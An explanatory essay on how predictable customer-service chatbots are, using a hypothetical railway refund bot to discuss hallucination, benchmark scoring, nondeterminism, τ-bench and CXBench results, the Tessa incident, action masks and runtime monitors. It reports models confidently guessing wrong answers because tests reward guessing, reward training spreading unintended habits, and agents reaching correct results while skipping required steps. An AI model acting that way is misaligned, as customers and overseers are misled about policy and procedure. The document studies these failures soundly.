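Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a widely used language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. It learns facts well if they follow patterns or appear in the text many times. But a person's name doesn't indicate their birthday, so if the text doesn't mention the date, the model can only produce a plausible one.

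Kalai and colleagues show that such errors follow even if the training text contains no mistakes. They imagine using the model to judge whether statements are valid, on a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. Their result is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's own statements that are wrong, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements. The term err_iiv ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") is the share of test statements that the model misjudges. The model counts as judging a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. The term δ measures one way in which the model's probabilities can differ from those of the training text.

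Suppose a person's birthday doesn't appear in the text, and a model gives all 365 dates the same probability. One date is valid and 364 are erroneous. Each date's probability of 1/365 is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as wrong. It therefore misclassifies the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is one half, and δ is zero. By the formula, at least 1 − 1/364 of the model's answers must be wrong, or about 99.7%. This agrees with the direct calculation, since a random date is wrong 364 times out of 365.

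A model can avoid these errors by writing "I don't know", but then its probabilities no longer match the training text, in which people usually state birthdays. This makes δ large, so the formula no longer guarantees errors. The result therefore describes models straight after pretraining, and later training can reduce the errors. For models at that stage, Kalai and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The refund rule for a single ferry connection may likewise appear on only one web page, while a railway's standard refund limit may appear on hundreds.

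Developers could teach models to admit ignorance during the later training, but most of the tests they use to compare models discourage it. In a later version of the same work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) surveyed popular tests and found that most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none.

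On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than its GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. In a test on four leading models, a method that makes a model decline when it seems unsure reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

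This shows which methods the tests favour, but not how much of any model's guessing is due to the tests. OpenAI writes in its plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, that tests don't directly cause false statements but set incentives that help them persist. A test could remove the incentive to guess by deducting L points for a wrong answer. Guessing would then raise the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeded L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three. A railway would want a high penalty, because a false promise of a refund can cost it much more than an unanswered question.

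### Missing, conflicting and late information

The railway can write the 30-day limit into the model's instructions, so the model no longer depends on what it learned about refunds in pretraining. But instructions can also leave gaps. For a monthly season ticket, "within 30 days of travel" doesn't specify which journey starts the 30 days. The flowchart bot would apply whatever the designer programmed or send its fallback, while a generative bot can pick an interpretation and state it as the railway's policy.

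Instructions can also conflict. The railway might add an old leaflet to the bot's reference material without noticing that it gives a 90-day limit. In a rule-based bot, the order of the rules determines which limit applies. In a generative bot, both limits are part of c, and the formula for the next token doesn't rank one above the other. How often the bot quotes each limit depends on its training and on the wording of the question.

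Customers also leave out details and often supply them later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how models handle a task given in pieces. One task asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In one version, the model received the whole problem at once. In another, a simulated user revealed it over several messages and could mention the melting last. A model that answered before learning about the melting would calculate three hours instead of the correct five.

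Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming and database queries. The models scored 90% on average when they received the whole task at once and 65% when they received it in pieces. The paper's abstract gives the average drop as 39%. A control version put all the pieces into one message to check whether the rewording caused the loss.

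The models' best attempts at a task got only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew much wider. Laban and colleagues found that models filled in missing details with assumptions, proposed complete answers too early, and then relied on those answers even after new information contradicted them. Scores fell even in conversations of only two turns.

Another language model played the user, and none of the tasks involved customer service. The models tested date from spring 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But the simulated users always supplied everything the model needed, which real customers don't always do. A refund bot could make the same kind of mistake if a customer asks for her money back and doesn't mention until three messages later that her employer bought the ticket. By then the bot may have promised to pay her, and it may base its later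 replies on that promise.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

After pretraining, developers train models further, often with rewards, to make them more helpful or give them a certain style. This can change replies that the developer never meant to change. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such change. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's replies, and "gremlin" 52% more often. The words were mostly metaphors, and OpenAI didn't find them alarming at the time.

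Mentions of goblins became more common with GPT-5.4. OpenAI then found that 66.7% of them were in replies to users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy", although Nerdy replies made up only 2.5% of the total. Goblins were therefore mentioned about 78 times as often in Nerdy replies as in all the others. The instructions for this personality asked for playful language, which partly explained the mentions.

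The rest came from training. OpenAI had used a reward to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward unintentionally gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem.

The company applied the reward only to Nerdy replies, but as the words became more frequent there during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in replies without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from one style to the others. It also described how the habit could reinforce itself if developers trained the model further on examples it had written, since many of them would contain the word "goblin". The training examples for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

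OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and that model used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the words in Codex, its programming assistant. Woolworths, by contrast, only had to delete Olive's lines about its mother.

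This account comes from OpenAI, the company that made the mistake, and the evidence that the habit spread is that two rates rose together. But OpenAI could compare answers from inside its training process, which outsiders usually can't do. A company that rents a model has even less information. If its supplier replaces the model with a new version, the chatbot's replies may change even though the company hasn't changed its instructions.

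A chatbot that mentions goblins in a conversation about train tickets does little harm. But suppose a supplier trains a model by rewarding a reassuring tone, and many of the reassuring examples promise customers their money back. A refund bot built on that model could start to make such promises more often, even though the supplier meant to reward only the tone.

### Useful replies that nobody foresaw

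White (2020), in *Unpacking the TED Policy in Rasa Open Source*, argues that a learned model in Rasa can respond well to unfamiliar conversations. Users change the subject, correct themselves and return to earlier topics, and a designer who writes rules for all of this soon has too many. When a trained model selects the replies, the designer adds example conversations instead, and the model applies their patterns to new ones.

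White was promoting her company's product, but Vlasov and colleagues had tested the idea on hotel and restaurant bookings in which customers asked unrelated questions or made small talk. They counted the test conversations in which a policy chose every action correctly. TED clearly outperformed a simpler neural network. It also matched an earlier policy that Rasa researchers had designed for such interruptions, except when there were very few training conversations.

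Some theoretical work suggests that a generative model's useful replies are hard to separate from its errors. Kalai and colleagues cite two studies which found that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training examples will either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A bot that often says "I don't know" makes fewer errors but leaves more customers without an answer.

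Suppose a customer writes that her ticket went through the washing machine and she can read only "RX48". None of the ten approved replies helps her. A generative bot might suggest that she look for the full number in her confirmation email, which solves her problem if the railway sends such emails. The bot could give her the same advice even if the railway doesn't send them and the bot's instructions don't mention emails.

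## How large is the difference in practice, and how far do restricted designs reduce it?

Researchers can measure how predictable a chatbot is by giving it the same job several times and comparing the results. Three measures are useful for the refund bot. Repeatability is whether it gives the same reply, word for word, to the same conversation. Robustness to rewording is whether it gives an equivalent reply when the customer rephrases a message. Repeated compliance is whether it follows the railway's written policy on every one of several attempts.

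A bot can do well on repeatability and badly on compliance, or the reverse. If the limit for claims is 30 days, a bot that always answers "You can claim within 90 days" is perfectly repeatable and always wrong. One that explains the 30-day limit in new words each time complies but isn't repeatable.

### The same message twice

The flowchart version of the refund bot is repeatable by design. A generative bot that samples its tokens isn't repeatable, but developers can turn the sampling down. A setting called the temperature, T, affects how the model's score for each token becomes a probability:

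P(token) = e^(score/T) / sum of e^(score/T) over all tokens.

A lower temperature gives the highest-scoring tokens a larger share of the probability. At zero the formula is undefined, so the software takes the highest-scoring token. This should remove randomness, but commercial models still give different replies to identical requests.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He, traces this to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

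A language model adds up many numbers for every token. The server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to split up the additions depends on the batch size. Splitting them differently can change the rounding, so a customer's reply can depend on how busy the service is, even though the model never mixes other people's messages with hers. A common explanation for this variation had been that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. Horace He rejects that explanation because repeating the same large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result each time.

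Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 had "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight had "New York City". Both are correct, but the model chooses each new word based on the words before it, so a small difference can lead to more differences later in the reply.

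Rounding can change the chosen token only if the top two scores are nearly equal. When the refund bot gives "30" a probability of 0.95 and "28" only 0.02, a busy server won't make it quote the wrong limit. But if a customer asks whether the 30 days for a season ticket begin with the first or last journey, the model might give "first" a probability of 0.41 and "last" 0.40, and the server's load could then change which answer she gets. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much rounding changes the probabilities themselves, across several models and processors. The effect was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

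The variation is avoidable. When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. Requiring repeatable answers can also slow down other customers' requests. In an experiment in *LLM-42* (2026), a server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 required a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and output fell to about 415. *CoRun* (2026) proposes a faster method, which fills each batch to a fixed size while the model is writing.

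Factors other than batch size can also change the answer. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent requests one at a time to keep batch size constant, and found that the answer can still change when a server reuses stored calculations for text it has already processed. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also identifies the number and version of the graphics processors as causes. A railway that rents its model from a supplier usually controls none of these factors.

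### The same question in other words

Rewording a message changes the flowchart bot's reply only if it changes the intent or the details that the first component extracts. "I want a refund" and "Can I have my money back?" get identical replies if the classifier gives both the same label. A generative model has no such step, so any change of wording can affect the reply.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One of their tests came from τ-bench (the Greek letter tau), a set of customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer and the tested model can look up and change records. They had GPT-4o write five rewordings of the instructions for each task and calculated

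robustness = success rate with rewordings / success rate with the original wording,

counting any result above 1 as 1. On *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the study's online leaderboard for airline tasks, the scores range from 0.74 to 1.00. Rabanser and colleagues found it counterintuitive that most models coped well with technical faults, such as a database that failed to respond, while many remained sensitive to superficial changes of wording.

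A score of 1.00 doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is robust to rewording. The agent that received it completed only 32.1% of the tasks, so there were few successes for rewording to turn into failures. The formula also compares totals, so gains and losses cancel out. If rewording makes a bot fail two refund requests it used to handle and succeed at two it used to fail, the score stays at 1.00 even though four outcomes have changed.

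### Following the policy every time

τ-bench introduced a measure called pass^k, the probability that a model succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. If the model succeeds with probability p each time, pass^k is p to the power k.

| Success on one attempt | Success on all 8 attempts |
|---|---|
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |

Researchers don't know p, so they estimate pass^k from repeated trials. If a model succeeds in c of n trials of a task, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. For example, five trials form ten pairs. If four of the trials succeeded, six of those pairs contain two successes, and the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. The benchmark then averages these estimates over all tasks.

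Two bots with the same average success rate can differ widely in pass^k. One refund bot might handle every kind of request correctly 90% of the time, which gives a pass^8 of 43% and leaves no particular group of customers to redirect to staff. Another might always handle nine kinds correctly and always fail on the tenth, season tickets. Its pass^8 is 90%, and the railway could deal with the remaining failures by sending season-ticket holders to staff.

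Each τ-bench task gives the model a written policy, tools and a simulated customer with a goal. *CAST* (2026) describes the benchmark's airline world as containing 500 customers, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and 13 tools. When Yao and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2024, GPT-4o completed fewer than half the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

Some of those failures came from errors in the benchmark, such as answer keys that contradicted the policy. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. On these tasks, labeled *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the best agent succeeded in 83.1% of attempts.

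The leaderboard also scores agents on how consistently they get the same outcome across five attempts at each task. The score is the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. Five successes or five failures give 1, while a three-to-two split gives 0.04. The best agent scored 0.77, about what an agent would score if it got the same result every time on 20 of 26 tasks and split three to two on the other six. The agent with an accuracy of 32.1% scored 0.69, higher than most of the more capable agents, largely because it failed so consistently.

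Those five attempts used temperature zero where the model's supplier allowed it. Suppliers of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, don't let users set the temperature. The simulated customer's messages can also vary, so the differences between attempts don't all come from rounding.

Newer tests in the τ-bench family are harder in different ways. In τ²-bench, the model must refuse the request in some tasks and carry it out in others. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), a task counts as a success only if the final records and the statements to the customer are both right. τ²-bench's telephone-company tasks also include steps that only the customer can take, such as changing a setting on her phone. systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* describes a later version, τ³-bench, released in March 2026 with corrected tasks, spoken conversations and a banking test.

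In the banking test, the model has to find the relevant rules among roughly 700 linked documents while it talks to the customer, instead of getting its policy in advance. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best models succeeded on about 25.5% of single attempts, and that their reliability fell sharply over repeated ones. Finding the documents was only part of the difficulty. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), the best models reached only about 40% even when the researchers put the essential documents in the instructions.

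The newest figures come from developers themselves. In October 2026, LLM Reference's *tau-bench* page listed the German company Aleph Alpha's own results for its model Kolibri-1: 94.7% on telecom tasks, 76.7% on airline, 69.9% on retail and 38.1% on banking. Nobody else appears to have checked them, and they aren't pass^k values. The telecom score is far above anything from 2024, but the model's results still vary so much by type of service that a railway can't use any one of them as an estimate for its refund bot.

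### The right result by the wrong steps

A test that checks mainly the final records can miss a broken rule. If the refund bot files a valid claim without looking up the ticket, the records look the same as if it had followed the policy. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 120 customer-service tasks based on requirements from American regulations. The tasks cover six fields, including banking, insurance and healthcare. In one, a customer disputes a card payment. The bank may require her to confirm the dispute in writing, but the bot must then tell her so and give her the address.

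Seven models attempted each task once, which made 840 conversations. The models reached the right result in 69.3% of them, but did so while following every required step in only 13.8%. The gap was wider in banking, where 94.3% of the conversations ended with the right result and 5.7% also followed the procedure.

Another language model judged the requirements that depended on a message's meaning, so its errors affect these figures. It agreed with a human expert 88.3% of the time on 120 conversations that both reviewed. The published error rates imply that the model passed 33 of these conversations and the expert 27, so the model was slightly too lenient on this sample. However, Yu and colleagues had used those conversations to improve the judge, so it may do worse on others. The seven models included GPT-5.4 but not GPT-6 Astra, which served only as a second judge and gave a similar overall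 pass rate.

Rabanser and colleagues reported much better compliance. On their leaderboard, the three best agents broke no rule in 97% to 99% of the airline tasks. But their judge checked only four broad requirements: verifying the customer's identity, avoiding unauthorised changes, charging or refunding the right amount, and resisting attempts to get around the policy. Yu's group checked 53 detailed obligations, such as giving a notice before asking for confirmation. A compliance rate is hard to interpret without the list of rules checked, because the models may well be good at avoiding serious violations and bad at completing every formality.

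### What rules lose

A flowchart can get a perfect compliance score and still be nearly useless. For example, a refund bot that passed every customer to staff would never promise money without a lookup, but it also wouldn't handle any refunds itself.

Old telephone systems show how often a cautious design can reject answers it has recognised correctly. *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* (Williams, 2010) reports figures from systems that AT&T ran for the public. When a system asked callers for a city and state, the speech recogniser got 77.6% of the answers right. Recognisers can't reliably detect their own errors, so these systems rejected answers recognised with too little confidence. They correctly accepted 60.3% and wrongly accepted 4.9%. If both figures are shares of all answers, the systems rejected about 35%, and roughly half of those had been recognised correctly.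 For yes-or-no questions, they rejected only about 9%.

Typed messages avoid speech recognition errors, but designers still can't foresee every situation. Williams estimated that a hand-drawn flowchart covers about 100 to 1,000 situations, far fewer than can arise in a conversation. He also compared three handwritten strategies with a learned one on a small simulated task, booking a journey between three cities. The learned strategy was trained by reward and kept a probability for each thing the caller might want. It did better than the handwritten strategies. It also beat a simpler learned strategy that kept only one guess about what the caller wanted, and this lead grew as the simulated speech recognition got worse.

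*Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog* (Bordes, Boureau and Weston, 2017) also compared the two kinds of policy, using the same restaurant bookings for both. On artificial conversations generated by a program, handwritten rules chose every reply correctly, as expected, because they could copy the program's logic. A neural network called a memory network chose 96.1% of replies correctly but completed only 49.4% of conversations without a mistake. On conversations between real people and a booking system, the network did better than the rules, choosing 41.1% of the recorded replies compared with 33.3%, but neither got a whole conversation right.

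As in the tests of Rasa's TED policy, the researchers counted matches with a recorded reply, so some of the "mistakes" may have been good answers. Still, the comparison shows why a designer might prefer either kind. The rules were perfect as long as customers behaved as the designer had assumed, but their accuracy fell more than the network's when customers didn't.

These comparisons measured how often each kind of policy completed its task or matched a transcript. None counted rule-breaking replies, such as promises to customers that the company never approved.

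### Tessa

Tessa, a chatbot designed to help prevent eating disorders, went from scripted to partly generative while it was in use. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered it on its website. Psychologists had written its original replies in advance. In a randomised trial published in 2022, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues assigned about 700 women at high risk either to Tessa or to a waiting list. At three and six months, the women with access to Tessa worried less about their weight and shape than those on the waiting list.

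The script had weaknesses too. In a separate study of its conversations, Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) cite a user who listed what she hated about herself, including her looks and personality. Tessa encouraged her to keep recognising her great qualities. A person had approved that sentence as a reply to users who had just described something they liked about themselves.

In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried Tessa and published its responses, which included advice to count calories, aim for a daily deficit and weigh herself every week. This advice can be dangerous for people with eating disorders. NEDA took Tessa offline within about a day.

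Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, told the American broadcaster NPR that it had upgraded the system in 2022 and added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. Cass said its contract with NEDA covered the change. NEDA's chief executive replied that nobody had told the charity about the change and NEDA wouldn't have approved it.

The trial therefore tested a different chatbot from the one Maxwell used, although both had the same name and purpose. The case doesn't show how often the new version gave harmful advice, because nobody published a count and Maxwell was testing it deliberately. But after the upgrade, searching the scripted replies was no longer enough to rule out dieting advice.

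### Rules that nominate, a model that chooses

Companies were reluctant to use learned policies long before language models could write replies. Paek and Pieraccini (2008), in *Automating spoken dialogue management design using machine learning*, examined how far the learning methods of the time could help developers of commercial telephone systems. They concluded that academic researchers who wanted to influence how companies build such systems needed to understand how companies deploy them. Pieraccini had co-written the paper that described VUI-completeness, the principle of specifying a system's behaviour for every situation.

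*From research to industry*, an article by the French telephone company Orange, explains the obstacles in more detail. A developer has to choose which facts about the conversation the model sees, since too few lead to bad decisions and too many make training very slow. The developer also needs a score that distinguishes good conversations from bad ones, but a caller who hangs up may have got what he wanted or given up. Developers preferred a simpler system whose code they could read and maintain, even after learning had halved the number of failed conversations.

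One answer is to let people decide what the bot may do and let training decide only among those options. Williams (2008), in *Integrating expert knowledge into POMDP optimization for spoken dialog systems*, ran a handwritten controller and a learned policy side by side. At each turn, the controller nominated one or more allowed actions. The learned policy, which estimated the long-term score of each action, then picked the nominated action with the highest estimate:

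m* = argmax Q(x, aₘ), taken over the nominated actions a₁ to a_M.

Here x is a short description of the conversation so far, and Q is the estimated score. The system can't choose an action that the controller didn't nominate, however high that action's estimated score.

Williams used the method for a telephone service that connected callers to any of 50,000 AT&T employees. On the first turn, the system could only ask for a name. It could ask for a city only if several employees shared the name, and it could transfer the call only after it had tried to confirm the person. Within these limits, the system learned when to confirm and when to ask again. It gained 20 points for a correct transfer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 1 for every action.

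He compared this combination with the existing handwritten service and with a learned policy that could take any action at any time. He trained each learned policy on 10 to 10,000 simulated calls and tested all three systems on 1,000 more. With enough training, both learned policies connected more callers correctly than the handwritten service, in calls of about the same length. The restricted policy reached that level after far fewer training calls, and its results varied less when he repeated the process. In this test, the restrictions didn't reduce the final success rate.

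The test somewhat favoured learning, because the same simulator produced both the training and test calls. Real callers might behave differently. AT&T installed one of the restricted policies on its internal phone system, but the results came from simulation.

The method suits the refund bot well. While the bot has no lookup result, its designer could allow only three actions: ask for the ticket number, look up a ticket, or pass the customer to staff. The manager would then approve a set of actions for each of the 42 decisions, instead of a single action. She couldn't predict which action a customer would get, but she would have approved every action in the set. This would restore most of what the companies wanted from a complete specification.

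Orange used the same idea in a service that booked appointments by phone. *Online reinforcement learning for spoken dialogue systems* (Putois, Laroche and Bretier) describes a design tool in which developers draw the conversation as usual but can add several alternatives at one point. The tool shows how well each alternative performs with real callers, and a learning program gradually chooses the better ones more often. Developers can delete any they don't like. A later project at Orange tried to make the learned choices readable by summarising all conversations in fewer than 20 typical situations.

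These designs address the objection about control better than the one about scoring. If callers often hang up during a long explanation, and the score counts every short call as a success, training will favour that explanation, even though a designer has approved every reply.

### Action masks

Nine years after his work on the telephone service, Williams applied the idea to neural networks. In *Hybrid Code Networks*, Williams, Asadi and Zweig (2017) combined a trained network with ordinary code and a fixed list of reply templates. The network gives every action a probability. The developer's code then produces an action mask, a list with a 1 for each action currently allowed and a 0 for each one that isn't. The program multiplies each probability by its mask value and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

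The table shows a mask applied to the confidences from the earlier TED example, in a case where the refund bot hasn't yet looked up the customer's ticket.

| Action | Before the mask | Mask | After the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a refund | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask for the ticket number | 0.23 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Pass to staff | 0.14 | 1 | 0.38 |

The mask makes it impossible for the bot to offer a refund without a lookup, but it also makes the network's confidence look higher than it was. The network gave "ask for the ticket number" only 0.23, which is below Rasa's usual fallback threshold of 0.3, and rescaling raised it to 0.62. A developer who wants to know when the network's predictions are unreliable should record how much probability the mask removed, which was 0.63 here.

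On the restaurant conversations with real people used by Bordes and colleagues, hybrid code networks chose the recorded reply about 55% of the time, compared with 33.3% for the handwritten rules and 41.1% for the memory network. They reproduced fewer than 2% of whole conversations exactly. Williams and colleagues also reported that their networks outperformed two rule-based systems that were already serving customers. The networks needed much less training data than other neural networks, they reported, because developers don't have to use examples to teach behavior that two lines of code can guarantee.

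A mask blocks only the errors its author anticipated. If the bot has approved one ticket and then refused a second, a mask that checks only for "a successful lookup" would still allow "I have filed your claim" for the second ticket, because the first ticket's lookup succeeded. The mask has to check that the successful lookup was for the ticket now under discussion.

### A language model that only interprets

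In Rasa's newer design, CALM (Conversational AI with Language Models), the language model translates the conversation into commands from a short list, such as "start this procedure", "record this detail", "cancel" or "ask the customer which of these she meant". Ordinary code then follows a procedure that the designer wrote, so the model doesn't choose the reply.

This helps with messages that a single intent can't describe, such as "RX4821, but how long do I have to claim?" The language model could record the ticket number and also start a procedure for questions about deadlines. If the designer has written that procedure, the customer reads the approved sentence about 30 days; otherwise, she gets a standard apology. The model can't compose its own answer, such as "You can claim within 90 days," in either case.

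*Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) compares the approach with the usual intent classifiers. The researchers found that chatbots took much less effort to build this way and could handle complex conversations, such as those with corrections or changes of subject, that were very hard for the older kind. They worked at Rasa and were evaluating the company's own product, and their experiments don't show how often a live service misinterprets its customers.

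Misinterpretation is the main remaining cause of unexpected responses. The list of commands is short, but the model can fill in their details with any value. If a customer writes "not RX4821, the other one", the model might record RX4821 anyway or use a number from earlier in the conversation. The bot would then follow its procedure correctly for the wrong ticket. The model's interpretation can also change with the customer's wording and the load on the server, although most of these changes won't affect the reply.

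Developers can also weaken the restriction. Rasa offers optional components that let a language model reword the designer's replies or answer questions from a company's documents. Rewording makes a bot sound less stiff, but the manager no longer approves the exact words that customers read. A model that answers from documents can quote the old leaflet with the 90-day limit.

### Restricting the last step

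Some designs let a language model conduct the whole conversation and restrict only the action that changes the company's records. Yu and colleagues built such a control into their test. The model could prepare a draft, such as a claim form, but couldn't submit it. Separate software submitted the draft only after the customer confirmed its details.

They compared GPT-5.4 under this arrangement with GPT-5.4 when it was responsible for submitting drafts itself. With all checks included, 20.8% of conversations passed both the outcome and the procedure checks with the control, and 0.8% passed without it. Most of this gap came from procedure checks that applied specifically to direct submission. When the researchers removed those checks and rescored the same conversations, the rate without the control was 18.3%, and the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance.

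As intended, the control prevented any draft from going through without the customer's confirmation. It had little effect on the other requirements, because most of them concern what the model tells the customer before she confirms. In 43.3% of the conversations with the control, GPT-5.4 got the right result but still broke a rule. A railway using the same control could be sure that its bot never files a claim the customer hasn't confirmed, but the bot could still tell her that she has 90 days to decide.

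## How can rules about a conversation expose a fault without naming the right reply?

A monitor with a rule that the limit is 30 days can flag "You have 90 days to decide" without a correct reply to compare it with. This is useful for a generative bot, because nobody can list all its good replies.

Software testers have long had the same difficulty with other programs. They call a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour a test oracle, and the difficulty of finding one the oracle problem. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, surveyed research on the problem from 1978, when the term "test oracle" first appeared, to 2012. They write that most testers in industry have no formal specification and must check results by hand. But a tester without a full specification may still be able to build a partial oracle, which settles only some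 questions about a program. The rule "the bot must not promise a refund before it has found a ticket" is a partial oracle because it rules out some conversations without choosing among the rest.

Barr and colleagues compare real oracles with an imaginary one that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. The refund rule isn't sound, because it accepts a reply about last night's football. It is complete if every correct conversation obeys it, in which case any violation is a real fault. Because the rule isn't sound, obeying it is only weak evidence that a conversation is correct.

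### Verdicts on an unfinished conversation

Runtime verification checks a running program against a written rule. It examines only the current conversation, rather than every path through a design as a model checker does, so it needs no model of the bot. This helps a railway that rents a language model and can't look inside it.

The monitor has to judge a conversation before it ends. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) defines three verdicts for this. The verdict is false if no continuation of the conversation could satisfy the rule, true if every continuation would satisfy it, and inconclusive otherwise. An opening that makes the verdict false is called a bad prefix. For example, the refund bot produces a bad prefix if it promises money before it has found a ticket.

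One of their examples has almost the same form as the refund rule. In their notation, the refund rule would be

¬promise U found,

which reads "no promise until found". Strictly, this formula also requires a lookup to succeed at some point. The railway would drop that demand, since some customers have no valid ticket, but the verdicts on an unfinished conversation stay the same. Bauer and colleagues show how to turn such a formula automatically into the smallest machine that gives each verdict as early as possible. For the refund rule, the machine has three states.

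| Verdict so far | The bot promises a refund | A lookup finds a ticket | Anything else happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive | False | True | Inconclusive |
| True | True | True | True |
| False | False | False | False |

These three rows judge every possible conversation, however long, although nobody has listed any of them.

A rule is a safety property if every violation of it has a bad prefix. Some reasonable requirements aren't safety properties, such as the requirement that every railway customer who asks for a member of staff eventually reaches one. No unfinished conversation can violate this, because a member of staff might still join, so a monitor could never raise an alarm. If the railway instead requires someone to join within three messages, the fourth message without a member of staff completes a bad prefix.

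After the first successful lookup, the three-row machine's verdict stays true for the rest of the conversation. If the customer then asked about a second ticket, the bot could promise a refund for it without looking it up, and the machine would miss the fault. The rule therefore needs a variable to record which ticket the bot found.

### Rules with variables in RV4Chatbot

RV4Chatbot, the framework by Gatti and colleagues, can use rules with variables. Added code called the decision wrapper sends each intent and each planned action to a monitor, which checks them. The chatbot continues as usual if the verdict is true or inconclusive.

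Because of the first check, either the user or the chatbot can trigger an alarm. In the simulated factory where Gatti and colleagues tried the framework, a user might ask for a robot to be placed where another object already stands. The chatbot would have done nothing wrong at that point, but the conversation would become unsafe if it obeyed.

The monitor is a separate program, so developers can write its rules in any language that produces these verdicts. They can also feed the chatbot a file of prepared messages before launch and use the same monitor as a test oracle.

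Gatti and colleagues chose a language called RML (Runtime Monitoring Language). The rule against putting an object on an occupied position is, in simplified notation,

Rules can expose a fault by defining which sequences of messages are allowed, without specifying the right reply when a sequence breaks them. For example, a rule can require that after a user asks to add an object at position (x, y) and the bot confirms, no later request asks to add an object at that position. The same rule then applies to each new object added. A second request for the same position violates the rule, even though the rule doesn't specify how the bot should respond to it.

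The word "let" introduces variables, which take their values from the first matching event. The asterisk means "any number of times", and the symbol ∧ means that the rest of the conversation must satisfy both parts. One part forbids another request for the same position, and the other is the whole rule again, starting afresh with the next object.

| Event | Result under the rule |
|---|---|
| User: "Add a robot in position (3, 5)" | x becomes 3 and y becomes 5 |
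| Bot confirms | No later request may name (3, 5) |
| User asks for a table at (4, 5) | Allowed; a new copy of the rule stores (4, 5) |
| Bot confirms | No later request may name (3, 5) or (4, 5) |
| User asks for a box at (3, 5) | Violation |

The last request is a real fault, because the robot is still there. Nobody had to write down where the box should go.

### A fault in the rule itself

Suppose the user removes the robot before asking for the box. Position (3, 5) is now empty, so the request is safe. But no event in the rule lifts the ban on (3, 5), so the request still counts as a violation. As printed, the rule forbids using a position twice, even if it has been emptied in between. Gatti and colleagues make the same assumption in their explanation, which treats a position as empty only if the user hasn't already asked to put something there.

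A further problem is that the factory rule, read literally, would reject the message "Remove the robot" itself. In their paper on *RV4JaCa*, an earlier system for monitoring messages between programs, Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues (2022) explain that an RML rule is violated whenever the next event is one it doesn't accept at that point. After the bot's confirmation, the factory rule accepts only another request to add an object.

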